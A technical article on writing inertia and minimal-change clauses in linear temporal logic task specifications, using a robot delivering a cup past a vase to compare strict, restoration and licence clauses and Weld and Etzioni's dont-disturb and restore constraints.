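# Inertia and minimal-change constraints in temporal logic task specifications

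## How a task formula leaves other changes open

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. People who build planners, robots and learning agents use it to specify tasks because a few symbols replace a paragraph of instructions, and a program can check whether a given run of the agent satisfies the formula. The formula specifies what has to happen but leaves open anything it doesn't mention, so an agent can satisfy it and still break a vase on the way.

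Inertia and minimal-change constraints are meant to limit, within the specification, the changes that a task formula leaves open. An inertia constraint requires unmentioned facts to keep their values. Under a minimal-change constraint, the preferred outcome is the one closest to the starting state among those that complete the task. Both ideas come from older AI research on describing actions, where "nothing else changes" had a different meaning. Confusing the two meanings can easily lead to a specification that doesn't protect anything.

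### Propositions, traces and two logics

Take a robot that has to bring a cup to the study of a house. Its specification starts from a vocabulary of propositions, statements that are true or false of the current state (planning papers call them fluents). This robot has four:

- *cup*: the cup is in the study
- *door*: the study door is open
- *lamp*: the hall lamp is on
- *vase*: the vase in the hall is intact

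A state is the set of propositions true in it, which gives 16 possible states. At the start, only *vase* is true. A trace is the sequence of states during one run. For example, in the trace {vase}, {vase, door}, {vase, door, cup}, the door opens and then the cup arrives.

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single trace. Besides *and*, *or* and *not*, LTL has operators for time. X φ is true at a step if φ is true at the next one. F φ is true if φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ if φ holds now and at every later step. φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that. The grammar in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) has only X and U as basic temporal operators, with F and G as shorthands. The robot's task is F cup, and the trace above satisfies it. The same trace satisfies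 G vase, and it satisfies ¬cup U door because the cup stays out of the study until the door opens.

LTL began as a logic of infinite traces, but a delivery ends, and *Time to Reason* (2026) names planning as one of the fields where traces of unbounded but finite length are more natural. The finite-trace version, LTLf, has the same syntax but differs at the last step, where X φ is always false because there is no next step. G X door is therefore false on every finite trace, even one where the door is open throughout. For this case, LTLf has a second operator, *weak next*, which is always true at the last step.

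Baier and McIlraith, in *Planning with Propositional Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, give a more troublesome example. On infinite traces, the pair G(p → X q) and G(q → X p) makes p and q follow each other forever once either becomes true. A finite trace ends, so the same pair prevents p and q from ever being true. Anyone who copies a formula written for infinite traces into a finite-trace planner should therefore check every X carefully.

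Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures from a state. AG means "at every reachable state" and EF means "some future leads to", so AG EF ¬door is true if, from every state the robot can reach, some future leads to a closed door, whether or not anyone actually closes it. LTL has no formula with this meaning. If the door works in one house but jams permanently once opened in another, every trace of the second house is also a possible trace of the first, where the robot can open the door and leave it open. Any LTL formula that holds on all traces of the first house therefore holds on all traces of the second, but AG EF ¬door holds only in the first.

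### The formula as an objective

A planner needs a model, which describes what each action does, and an objective, which separates good runs from bad ones. Baier and McIlraith keep the two separate by defining a planning problem as an initial state, a domain description that gives the actions' preconditions and effects, and a temporal formula that gives the goal. Their method translates the formula into a finite automaton, which reads a run state by state, and encodes the automaton in an ordinary planning problem whose goal is for the automaton to end in an accepting state.

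The automaton for F cup needs two states, say *waiting* and *done*. It moves from *waiting* to *done* at the first step on which *cup* is true and stays in *done* whatever comes next. No transition tests *door*, *lamp* or *vase*.

When actions can have several results, a fixed list of actions may not be enough, so the planner looks for a strategy instead, while the formula stays the same. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) describes the standard aim as a strategy that fulfils the formula however the environment responds.

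In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* that the goal condition in planning and the reward function in reinforcement learning may each be incomplete. An engineer can turn F cup into a reward function by running the formula's automaton alongside the environment and rewarding the agent when the automaton reaches *done*. An agent that drives through the vase then receives the same reward as one that goes round it.

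A trace that satisfies F cup still satisfies it however the values of *door*, *lamp* and *vase* are changed at any step. These three propositions have eight combinations of values, so a satisfying trace with five steps after the start has 8⁵ = 32,768 variants with the same values for *cup*, and all of them satisfy the formula. Most of them could never happen in a real house (the vase mends itself, or the lamp flickers with nobody near it), and the model excludes those. The formula does not distinguish between the ones that can happen.

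F cup also leaves the cup's final location open. It is true as soon as the cup has been in the study for one step, even if the robot then carries it back to the kitchen. Baier and McIlraith add a constant, *final*, which is true only in the last state. With it, the stricter task becomes G(final → cup), which requires the cup to be in the study at the end but still places no constraint on the vase.

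Klassen and colleagues quote Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that an objective function covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". A purely indifferent agent would break the vase only by chance. But planners usually prefer plans that are short or use few resources, and learning agents usually value early reward more than late reward. If the straight line down the hall runs through the vase, the agent has a reason to take it, and F cup gives it no reason not to.

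### Side effects

Klassen and colleagues count as a side effect any change to the state that results from executing a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. If the robot can only enter through the study door, it has to open the door, but an open door at the end is still a side effect because the goal mentions only the cup.

The definition also does not specify whether a side effect is harmful, which depends on whom it affects. In the paper's example, a robot's plan leaves it holding a screwdriver, which is good for the robot but bad for everyone else who needs one.

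For planning problems with a fixed vocabulary, they define side effects so that a program can count them. A proposition is a side effect if it is false at the start, true at the end and absent from the goal. If it is true at the start and false at the end, its negation is the side effect. When the goal is *cup*, a run from {vase} to {cup, door} therefore has two side effects, *door* and *not vase*. This definition compares only the first and last states, so a door that the robot opens and later shuts does not count. Further clauses in the objective can forbid both lasting and temporary changes.

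### Two meanings of "nothing else changes"

In AI the phrase has a longer history as a statement about actions. Suppose a program has to deduce the result of a sequence of actions. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules: an object has colour c after someone paints it c, and it has position p after someone moves it to p. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The two rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but they don't determine its colour, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

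The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, which state that an action leaves a given fact unchanged. For example, moving an object does not alter its colour. But most actions leave most facts unchanged, so a model with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. Lecture slides from Toronto Metropolitan University put the worst case at about twice that, with separate axioms for facts that stay true and facts that stay false. For 50 actions and 100 propositions, that is about 10,000 axioms.

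This is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) traces the attempts to solve it. Early attempts selected the interpretations with as little unexplained change as possible. Hanks and McDermott found a counterexample, the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots. The victim dies in the intended interpretation, but in another the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. Each interpretation contains an abnormal change that the other lacks, so this criterion does not favor either one.

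Reiter's solution of 1991 drops the preference. It gives each proposition a single *successor state axiom*, which covers every way in which an action can make the proposition true or false. In the notation of Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, for any action $a$ that is possible in situation $s$,

$$F(do(a,s)) \equiv \gamma_F^+(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^-(a,s)\big)$$

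Here $do(a,s)$ is the situation after the action, $\gamma_F^+$ stands for the conditions under which the action makes $F$ true, and $\gamma_F^-$ for those under which it makes $F$ false. In the worked example, which is close to the vase case, an object is broken after an action if the action dropped it and it was fragile, if the action set off a bomb next to it, or if it was already broken and the action did not repair it.

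For the vase in the hall, in a house where nobody can mend it and only a straight drive down the hall can break it, the axiom is short:

$$\mathit{vase}(do(a,s)) \equiv \mathit{vase}(s) \land a \neq \mathit{drive\_straight}$$

Opening the door and switching on the lamp need no frame axioms about the vase, because the formula already covers them. The number of axioms now grows with the number of propositions instead of with the number of propositions times the number of actions. This approach assumes completeness. If the modeller forgets that a slammed door can also topple the vase, the axiom wrongly implies that the vase survives. With that proviso, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical frame problem more or less solved.

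None of this protects the vase, because a planner can correctly predict from the axiom above that the straight drive will break it and still choose that drive to achieve F cup. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) calls the traces that a planning domain's model permits its *legal traces*. Frame axioms and successor state axioms remove traces from the legal set, such as one on which the vase shatters because the lamp went on. The objective defines the set of traces that count as success, and the planner needs its runs to be in both sets. A perfect solution to the frame problem makes the legal set accurate, but an accurate set still includes the trace with the broken vase, and that trace satisfies F cup.

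An inertia clause is part of the objective, a rule that the agent could break but must not. The simplest case is G vase. A reviewer can tell an inertia clause from a frame axiom by imagining the line deleted. Deleting a frame axiom weakens the planner's predictions, so it can no longer deduce that the vase survives the opening of the door. If the line is an inertia clause, the predictions stay the same and the planner accepts more plans.

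Putting the constraint in the wrong place can lead to the damage it was meant to prevent. Suppose the author wants to protect the vase and writes into the model that *vase* keeps its value under every action. The planner then predicts that the straight drive is harmless and picks it because it is short, and the robot smashes the vase. Tools that treat the specification as one implication, from assumptions about the environment to the agent's goal, allow a similar mistake. If G vase is among the assumptions, a run on which the vase breaks makes the assumptions false and the implication true, so the robot satisfies its specification by breaking the vase, whether or not the cup arrives.

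In software specification, "changes nothing else" has both meanings at once. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *"And nothing else"*, collect cases where the usual way of specifying a procedure, by what must hold before and after it runs, produces specifications that are long and hard to change. They attribute this to having no way to say that the procedure changes nothing else unless the specification states otherwise, and they relate the gap to the frame problem. The programmer who writes the procedure must ensure that it changes nothing else, as an agent must satisfy an inertia clause, while the programmer who calls it can assume this, as one assumes a frame axiom. A task specification for an agent needs both meanings and has to keep them in separate places.

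### Four ways to deliver the cup

In the house example, the door is the only way into the study. At the start, the door is closed, the lamp is off and the vase is whole. Four plans complete the task F cup.

Plan A takes the straight line down the hall, breaks the vase, and leaves the study door open. Plan B goes round the vase and also leaves the door open. Plan C goes round the vase and closes the door afterwards, but its trolley scratches the floor. Plan D is plan C with the trolley lifted, which takes more effort but the same number of steps. No proposition describes the floor, so the scratch appears in no trace, and plans C and D satisfy the same formulas over this vocabulary.

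| | *cup* | *door* | *lamp* | *vase* | Floor (no proposition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | false | true | unmarked |
| End of plan A | true | true | false | false | unmarked |
| End of plan B | true | true | false | true | unmarked |
| End of plan C | true | false | false | true | scratched |
| End of plan D | true | false | false | true | unmarked |

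## Writing clauses that keep unmentioned facts fixed

The simplest way to forbid side effects inside a specification is to add one clause for each proposition in the vocabulary that the task doesn't mention. In the house example, the task F cup mentions only *cup*, so the specification gains clauses on *door*, *lamp* and *vase*. The vase gets a clause even if nobody foresaw that it was in danger.

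### Strict clauses

The strict clause for a proposition p is G(p ↔ X p): at every step, p has the value that it will have at the next step. On infinite traces this is the same as requiring p to be always true or always false:

$$G(p \leftrightarrow X p) \;\equiv\; G\,p \lor G\,\neg p$$

To prove it from left to right, suppose a trace satisfies the left side. If p is true at step 0, the biconditional at step 0 makes p true at step 1, the biconditional at step 1 makes it true at step 2, and by induction p is true at every step. If p is false at step 0, the same argument shows that it is false at every step. For the other direction, if p never changes on a trace, it has the same value at any two neighbouring steps, which is all the left side requires.

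A strict clause permits no change at all, however brief. That suits the vase and things like a smoke alarm, where even a minute's interruption is harmful. It is too strict for the door, because the robot may not open it even to shut it again two steps later.

A strict clause on the vase is slightly weaker than G vase. If the vase is already broken when the robot starts, G vase is false from the first step, so no plan can satisfy it, but the strict clause lets the vase stay broken. The author can therefore reuse the strict clause in another house without checking its initial state.

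The two equivalent forms are not interchangeable in every tool. Many robot tools accept only a fragment of LTL called GR(1), for which they can compute controllers quickly. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes the fragment as allowing G in front of a condition on current and next values. G(p ↔ X p) fits that pattern directly, but G p ∨ G ¬p does not, because it is a choice between two G formulas.

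### The last step of a finite trace

In a finite-trace planner, G(p ↔ X p) means G ¬p. X p is false at the last step whatever the value of p, so p ↔ X p holds there only if p is false. The clause also requires p to have the same value at each earlier step as at the next, so p must be false throughout the trace.

This mistake is easy to miss. *Door* and *lamp* start false, so their clauses behave as intended and pass any test. *Vase* starts true, so its clause rules out every plan, and the author may look for the fault in the model of the hall rather than in the clause. Replacing X with weak next, which is always true at the last step, reverses the problem. G(p ↔ weak next p) is equivalent to G p, so the vase clause works and the other two rule out every plan.

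The correct version does not test the step after the last one. With the constant *final*, it is

$$G(\neg \mathit{final} \rightarrow (p \leftrightarrow X p))$$

A tool without the constant final can use X true in place of ¬final, because X true holds at every step except the last. The clause G p ∨ G ¬p has the same meaning on finite and infinite traces because it contains no X, so it is the safer choice wherever the tool accepts it. A reviewer can check any version by evaluating it on a one-step trace. Nothing can change in such a trace, so a correct strict clause is true for either value of p.

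### Restoration clauses

A restoration clause lets p change on the way and requires its starting value at the end:

$$(p \rightarrow FG\,p) \land (\neg p \rightarrow FG\,\neg p)$$

The two implications are outside any G, so they depend on the value of p at the first step. FG p means that from some step onwards p is always true. The robot may open and shut the door any finite number of times, as long as the door eventually stays in the state it started in.

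"Eventually" has no deadline. A robot that has left the door open for a month has not yet violated the clause, and a monitor watching an infinite run can never report a violation, because the robot could still close the door later. An author who cares how long the door stays open has to add a bound, such as G(door → X(¬door ∨ X ¬door)), which requires the door to be closed within two steps. If the robot never finishes its task, but keeps delivering cups and opens the door for every delivery, FG ¬door is unsatisfiable. The author probably wants GF ¬door in that case, which requires the door to be closed again and again.

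On finite traces FG p is true exactly when p is true at the last step, so the clause shortens to

$$p \leftrightarrow F(\mathit{final} \land p)$$

For the propositions it covers, this forbids precisely what Klassen and colleagues count as side effects.

The four plans for delivering the cup show what each form permits. The table lists the clauses each plan breaks when the specification has one clause each for *door*, *lamp* and *vase*.

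| Plan | Three strict clauses | Three restoration clauses |
|---|---|---|
| A: straight through the vase, door left open | reject (*door*, *vase*) | reject (*door*, *vase*) |
| B: round the vase, door left open | reject (*door*) | reject (*door*) |
| C: round the vase, door shut, floor scratched | reject (*door*) | accept |
| D: as C, with the trolley lifted | reject (*door*) | accept |

The strict clauses reject everything because the robot has to open the study's only door. The next section covers how to permit such changes. The restoration clauses accept both C and D, whether or not the floor is scratched.

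An author can mix the forms, with a strict clause on *vase* and a restoration clause on *door*. In this house, a restoration clause on *vase* would reject the same plans as a strict one, since nobody can mend the vase. If the house had a tube of glue, the robot could break the vase and glue it back together, which would violate the strict clause but satisfy the restoration clause, provided that *vase* is true of a glued vase.

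### What the clauses cost

Each proposition adds one clause of fixed length, so the formula grows linearly, but the automaton that a planner builds from it can grow much faster. To enforce strict clauses on n propositions, a deterministic automaton must store the starting values so that it can compare every later state with them. It needs one state for before the trace begins, one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of starting values, and one rejecting state for traces on which something has changed. No two of these can merge, because each allows a different set of values at the next step. The total is 2ⁿ + 2 states: 10 for the three clauses in the house, 1,026 for ten propositions and 1,048,578 for twenty.

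Restoration clauses on finite traces need about twice as many automaton states. For each combination of starting values, the automaton needs one state for when every proposition has its starting value and another for when at least one differs. It needs no rejecting state, since a later step can always restore the starting values. Including the initial state, the total is 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1, or 2,049 for ten propositions.

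Both costs disappear if the author knows the starting state. The strict clauses then reduce to fixed literals, that is, to propositions and negated propositions:

$$G(\neg\mathit{door} \land \neg\mathit{lamp} \land \mathit{vase})$$

Two automaton states are enough for this, however many propositions are in the brackets. The restoration clauses reduce in the same way to F(final ∧ ¬door ∧ ¬lamp ∧ vase). A classical planning problem already includes its initial state, so a short script can write the literals from it, but the script has to run again for every new problem. If somebody switches on the hall lamp overnight and yesterday's literals are still in the file, G ¬lamp is false before the robot moves.

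Kress-Gazit and colleagues look for a controller that works from any permitted initial state, and even then strict clauses add little computation. Their algorithm searches a game between robot and environment whose states are truth assignments to all the propositions. A clause such as G(p ↔ X p) only removes moves from the game. It needs no extra memory, because as long as the clause has held, the current value of p is its starting value. The algorithm takes time cubic in the number of game states, whereas synthesis from arbitrary LTL formulas can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

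Restoration clauses can't be simplified this way, because once the door has moved, its current position no longer shows where it started. GR(1) also can't express FG φ, which the infinite-trace version needs. According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, it can express that φ holds forever from immediately after some event, which suggests a workaround. The specification writer gives the robot an extra proposition *done* and writes G(done → X done), G(done → ¬door) and GF done. The robot must eventually set *done* to true, and the door must stay shut from then on. If other people use the door, this is stricter than FG ¬door, because the robot has to detect when the door has closed for the last time.

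### What counts as "mentioned"

The second step of the procedure is to cross out what the task mentions, and a program that does this by scanning the formula for names will make mistakes. Adding (q ∨ ¬q) to the task, for any proposition q, doesn't change the task's meaning, because the addition is true in every state. But q now appears in the formula, so the program drops q's clause. If the task is F cup ∧ (vase ∨ ¬vase) and everything else has a restoration clause, a robot can drive through the vase, deliver the cup, shut the door and still satisfy the specification.

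Tautologies like vase ∨ ¬vase get into specifications by accident. A person might well ask for the cup "whether or not the lamp is on", and a literal translation of that is F(cup ∧ (lamp ∨ ¬lamp)). Templates and automatic translators can also produce such tautologies.

The fix is to check which variables the formula depends on instead of which names it contains. For propositional logic, *Dependence in Propositional Logic* (Fang, Wan and colleagues, 2018) describes a formula as dependent on a variable if the variable occurs in every equivalent formula. The paper's example, (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ ¬c), depends on a and b but not on c, because it is equivalent to a ∨ b, which does not contain c. Equivalent formulas always depend on the same variables, even when they contain different names.

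The same idea applies to temporal formulas. A task depends on p if there are two traces that differ only in the values of p and only one of them satisfies the task. This can be tested by replacing p with *true* throughout the task and using an LTL tool to check whether the result is equivalent to the original. If it is, the task does not depend on p, and p keeps its clause. For example, replacing lamp in F(cup ∧ (lamp ∨ ¬lamp)) gives F(cup ∧ true). Both formulas are equivalent to F cup, so lamp keeps its clause.

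Dependence is still a coarse criterion. The task F(cup ∧ vase), which requires the cup to arrive while the vase is whole, depends on *vase*, so the clause that keeps *vase* fixed is dropped, and the robot may smash the vase a moment after the delivery. Fang and colleagues also use a finer notion that tracks polarity, so that a formula can depend on p without depending on ¬p. The task requires *vase* to be true but never requires it to be false, so the specification can keep the one-sided clause G(vase → X vase), adjusted for the last step if traces are finite.

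Even with this test, the effect of an inertia clause depends on how the author chose the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary replaces *door* with *match*, a proposition that is true when *door* and *cup* have the same value. The new vocabulary describes exactly the same states. At the start both *door* and *cup* are false, so *match* is true. When the cup arrives, a restoration clause on *match* requires the door to end up *open*, and the specification rejects plans C and D for closing it. The example is artificial, but the dependence on vocabulary is general. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025), which studies robots that find their way by detecting landmarks, shows that the exact choice of propositions affects which tasks a logical formula can specify, sometimes counterintuitively. Inertia clauses work best when each proposition describes one thing that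 can change by itself.

### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

Before most of these tools existed, Weld and Etzioni (1994) distinguished holding a fact fixed from putting it back. *The First Law of Robotics* proposes a standing constraint on planning agents for each, *dont-disturb* and *restore*. In one of its motivating cases, a software agent is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files. The paper assumes that the agent knows the complete initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that the description of each action lists all its effects, which are predictable.

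*Dont-disturb* takes a logical sentence C, in which a free variable stands for every object. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ of objects for the free variables,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

The constraint dont-disturb(C) requires every instance of C that holds at the start to hold after each action. To protect the LaTeX files, the user writes dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)), which requires each f to be on tape or still exist as a file. Deleting a file with no backup violates this constraint because both conditions become false. One line covers every file on the disk, whereas the propositional procedure would need at least one clause per file.

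For a sentence without variables, the same condition on a trace is C → G C. Because this is an implication, the agent only has to avoid creating new violations. If C requires all of Gore's files to be unreadable to others and one of them is already readable, the agent does not have to protect that one. A later section covers fixing violations that other people caused.

Weld and Etzioni say that dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) is legal and forbids the agent to change the truth value of any instance of P, but their definition, read literally, makes it forbid nothing. P(x) ∧ ¬P(x) is false in every state, so W₀ never entails an instance of it and the definition's "if" condition is never met. To get the intended strict clause on everything P describes, an implementation should state two separate constraints. Dont-disturb(P) keeps true instances true, and dont-disturb(¬P) keeps false instances false.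 For a single proposition, the pair amounts to (P → G P) ∧ (¬P → G ¬P), which is again G P ∨ G ¬P.

Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because each constraint only preserves something that is true in the starting state, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Ordinary behavioural rules have no such guarantee, and for rules in full first-order logic, consistency is undecidable. Even small sets of rules can contradict themselves in practice. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote ten rules for a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice. Their first version of one rule about cats overlooked that a dog might turn up at the same moment. It contradicted two other rules, so the tool could not produce a controller.

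Constraints can be consistent with one another and still rule out the goal. The three strict clauses in the house example can all be satisfied together, but they make F cup impossible.

### Planning under the two constraints

The planner in Weld and Etzioni's scheme checks each action before adding it to the plan. For every effect E of the action and every constraint C, it computes a condition, violation(E, C), under which the effect would make C false. If the effect makes P false and the constraint is P ∨ Q, the violation condition is ¬Q. An answer of *false* means that there is no conflict. For any other answer the planner has to choose one of four repairs:

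- *Disavow*: E was already true in the initial state, so the action does no new damage and may go in.
- *Confront*: the action causes E only when some condition S holds, so the planner adds the subgoal that S is false when the action runs.
- *Evade*: the planner arranges that the violation condition will be false after the action, by working out what has to hold beforehand.
- *Refuse*: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

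Suppose a planner can free disk space by deleting paper.tex, and the deletion counts as a violation if paper.tex is not on tape. Disavowing fails because the file exists at the start, and confronting fails because deletion removes the file unconditionally. The planner can still evade the violation by archiving the file first, or refuse to delete it.

One call to the test takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of literals in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint when written as a conjunction of disjunctions. Among the repairs, refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time linear in the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time linear in the size of S. The effect on the search as a whole has no such simple bound. Refusals leave fewer branches to explore, but they can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan or never halt.

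*Restore* is the weaker constraint. With G as the goal and Wₙ as the final state, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } \big(W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta\big)$$

For example, restore(compressed(f)) requires the agent to recompress anything it uncompressed on the way to its goal. The last disjunct exempts instances that the goal contradicts. If this disjunct is dropped and P is a sentence without variables, restoring both P and ¬P gives the restoration clause above.

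The two definitions belong to a strict ranking that puts safety first, then the goal, then tidiness. If the agent can only free disk space by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the order. If it can only carry out an order by leaving a file uncompressed, it should carry out the order. The formula for *restore* only partly captures this ranking, since it exempts a mess when the goal *entails* it, and "print the letter" does not entail "leave the letter uncompressed" even when there is no other way to print it. In practice, the algorithm supplies the rest of the ranking by dropping cleanup goals it cannot achieve.

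That algorithm first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then checks the effects of the plan's actions and adds a cleanup goal wherever an effect makes a condition false that *restore* covers and that held at the start. Cleaning can make new messes (wiping the counter puts crumbs on the floor), so the algorithm checks every cleanup action in the same way.

A sensible specification for the house uses dont-disturb(vase) and restore(¬door). The straight drive makes *vase* false, and none of the first three repairs applies, so the planner rejects that action and routes the robot around the vase. Opening the door passes the safety test, the second phase adds a closed door as a cleanup goal, and the result is plan C or plan D. With restore(vase) in place of dont-disturb(vase), the first phase may pick the straight drive because it is short. The vase can't be mended in the second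 phase, so the planner drops that cleanup goal, and the robot closes the door but leaves the vase broken.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this weakness. Letting the second phase reopen decisions from the first would fix it, but could require an exhaustive search through all the ways of achieving the goal. They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they examined, which they attribute to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible. They don't say how many cases they examined, and their report is better evidence about reversible actions, such as compressing files, than about irreversible ones, such as breaking a vase. In practice, anything the agent cannot undo belongs under *dont-disturb*.

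They also considered asking an agent to prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless. They found this elegant but rejected it as computationally intractable. That objection still holds for unrestricted LTL synthesis, but it mostly doesn't apply to strict clauses in GR(1) or to fixed literals with a known initial state.

### What specification tools add by themselves

LTLMoP, the Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning toolkit, turns restricted English into LTL and then into a robot controller. In *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, Lignos, Raman and colleagues connected it to a parser for ordinary English and described the macros that generate the formulas. None of the macros they list holds an unmentioned proposition fixed, though the toolkit would be a natural place for a default such as "and change nothing else". "Go to the hallway" produces three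 formulas about a proposition that records whether the robot has visited the hallway: it starts false, it becomes true on a visit and stays true, and it must eventually be true. Other macros produce repeated goals. For a complicated command such as carrying meals to patients, the user has to write the LTL explicitly, including the rule that the robot may only pick something up when it is holding nothing.

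LTLMoP does add something that looks like inertia. Raman, Xu and Kress-Gazit, in *Avoiding Forgetfulness*, start from the instruction "If you are given an order then go to the kitchen". The direct translation, GF(order → kitchen), needs no trip to the kitchen if the order signal keeps switching off again. Their tool therefore creates a memory proposition m and the clause

$$G\big(X m \leftrightarrow (X\,\mathit{order} \lor m)\big)$$

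Once m is true, it remains true. This rule is half of a strict clause, and the tool applies it to its own record of events. The user never sees m in the English text. The kitchen door and everything else in the building can change as before.

Elsewhere authors write such clauses by hand, both as assumptions about the environment and as requirements on the system. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that looks for a character called Nemo in four regions of a map. One clause keeps the sensor value for Nemo fixed while the robot is in any other region. This is an assumption about the environment, so it serves as a frame axiom. Another clause requires the robot to keep its position whenever it sees Nemo. This is a requirement on the robot, so it is a conditional inertia clause. The specification language Spectra (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) marks assumptions with the keyword *asm* and guarantees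 with *gar*, so a reviewer who finds a line like station = next(station) should check the keyword first.

Maoz and Ringert also report a side effect in hardware. They synthesized a controller for a Lego forklift from a specification with rules about obstacles, stations and an emergency button. The controller lifted again when the fork was already loaded, which satisfied every rule but destroyed the lifting mechanism. They repaired the specification by adding a variable called *loaded*, with rules for updating it, and forbidding lifting while loaded. One of the update rules, written by hand, keeps *loaded* unchanged while the lift has nothing to acknowledge. Freezing the existing variables would not have fixed the problem, because none of them tracked whether the fork was loaded.

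Tools that add inertia clauses by default are hard to find, even among systems from 2025 and 2026, so an author will probably have to write the clauses by hand or generate them with a script.

The LTLMoP work helps more when the clauses turn out to be too strong. The system Lignos and colleagues describe looks for a minimal set of requirements that still makes the task impossible. One of its methods removes the safety requirements one at a time and tests whether the robot can then achieve its goal. It keeps a requirement in the set if removing it makes the goal achievable, and drops the others. With the three strict clauses in the house, removing the lamp clause or the vase clause changes nothing, since the robot still can't enter the study. Removing the door clause lets it in. The report to the author would therefore contain the goal F cup, the strict clause on *door*, and the model's rule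 that nobody gets into the study through a closed door.

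## Permitting the changes a task needs

A conflict report like this one shows which clause blocks the task, but the author still has to decide how far to relax it. Deleting the door clause is the quickest fix, but it usually allows too much.

### Requested, instrumental and consequential changes

The cup's arrival in the study is a *requested* change, because the formula requires it. Opening the door is *instrumental*: the robot has to do it on the way, but the door doesn't have to be open at the end. We can add a fifth proposition, *kitchen*, for "the cup is in the kitchen", which is true at the start. Its change to false is *consequential*, because the cup can't still be in the kitchen when it reaches the study.

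Writing one clause for each unmentioned proposition exempts only the requested change. It also produces clauses for *door* and *kitchen*, and a strict clause on either one makes the task impossible.

A restoration clause works for the door, because the robot can shut it behind itself with one extra step, but it does not work for *kitchen*. If the task is G(final → cup), a restoration clause on *kitchen* rules out every plan, because the cup would have to end up in both rooms. If the task is only F cup, the specification allows an absurd plan in which the robot takes the cup to the study and then carries it back to the kitchen.

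An author who has a model and a planner can sort the propositions with two tests, using the stricter task G(final → cup). The first test adds a strict clause on p alone. If the planner finds a plan, the task doesn't need p to change and the clause can stay. If not, the second test replaces the strict clause with a restoration clause. If the planner now finds a plan, the change is instrumental and the robot can undo it. If there is still no plan, the change is either consequential or irreversible (like breaking a seal), and p needs an exemption.

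Testing propositions one at a time can miss a conflict. If the study had two doors, each door's strict clause would pass by itself because the robot could use the other door, but the two clauses together would keep the robot out. The author therefore has to run the planner again with all the clauses that passed.

### When every plan scores zero

A planner can report that a specification has no solution, but a learning agent usually can't. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for a run that satisfies the whole formula and 0 for any other run. With a strict clause on *door*, every policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) has an expected reward of zero. The reward therefore doesn't favor going round the vase over smashing it or standing still. If moving also carries a penalty, the agent learns to stand still.

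During training, this looks like a hard task that the agent hasn't solved yet. An LTL satisfiability checker won't reveal the problem by itself, because F cup ∧ G ¬door is satisfiable. It holds on a trace where the cup appears in the study behind a closed door, and only the model of the house excludes that trace. An author without a model can steer the robot through one acceptable delivery by hand, record the trace, and evaluate each clause on it. Any clause that is false on this trace is too strong.

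Even a satisfiable formula leaves the agent indifferent after the first violation. Suppose a strict clause forbids any change to the vase, and the robot accidentally knocks it on the way down the hall. The formula is now false whatever happens next, so the robot has no reason to deliver the cup, shut the door or leave the lamp alone. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of an accidental violation, about 63 per cent of hundred-step runs contain at least one. Scoring each clause separately would keep the remaining clauses relevant, but someone would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

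### Four repairs for the door

Below, only the treatment of the door varies. The vase keeps its strict clause, the lamp keeps its restoration clause, and *kitchen* has an exemption.

Dropping the door clause makes the task possible. However, the specification then also accepts plan B, which leaves the door open, and plans in which the robot repeatedly opens and shuts the door.

A *change licence* is narrower. It lets a proposition change only when some listed event occurs:

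$$G\big(\neg(p \leftrightarrow X p) \rightarrow e\big)$$

Here e is the disjunction of the events in the list. If the list is empty, e is false and the licence is the strict clause. For the door, e could be *at_door*, a new proposition meaning "the robot is at the study door". This forbids the robot from opening the door by remote control from the kitchen and leaving it open for the whole trip. But plan B satisfies the licence, because the robot was at the door when it opened the door.

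On finite traces, the licence needs the same ¬final guard as a strict clause. Without the guard, a door left open at the last step counts as changing at that step. Plan B ends with the robot inside the study, so the faulty licence rejects it and appears to work correctly.

If the list is too short, the original failure returns. Suppose the author lists "the robot is at the door carrying the cup", which sounds closer to the task, and adds a restoration clause. Plans C and D violate the licence because they shut the door after the robot has put the cup down. Plans A and B leave the door open, which violates the restoration clause, so all four plans fail.

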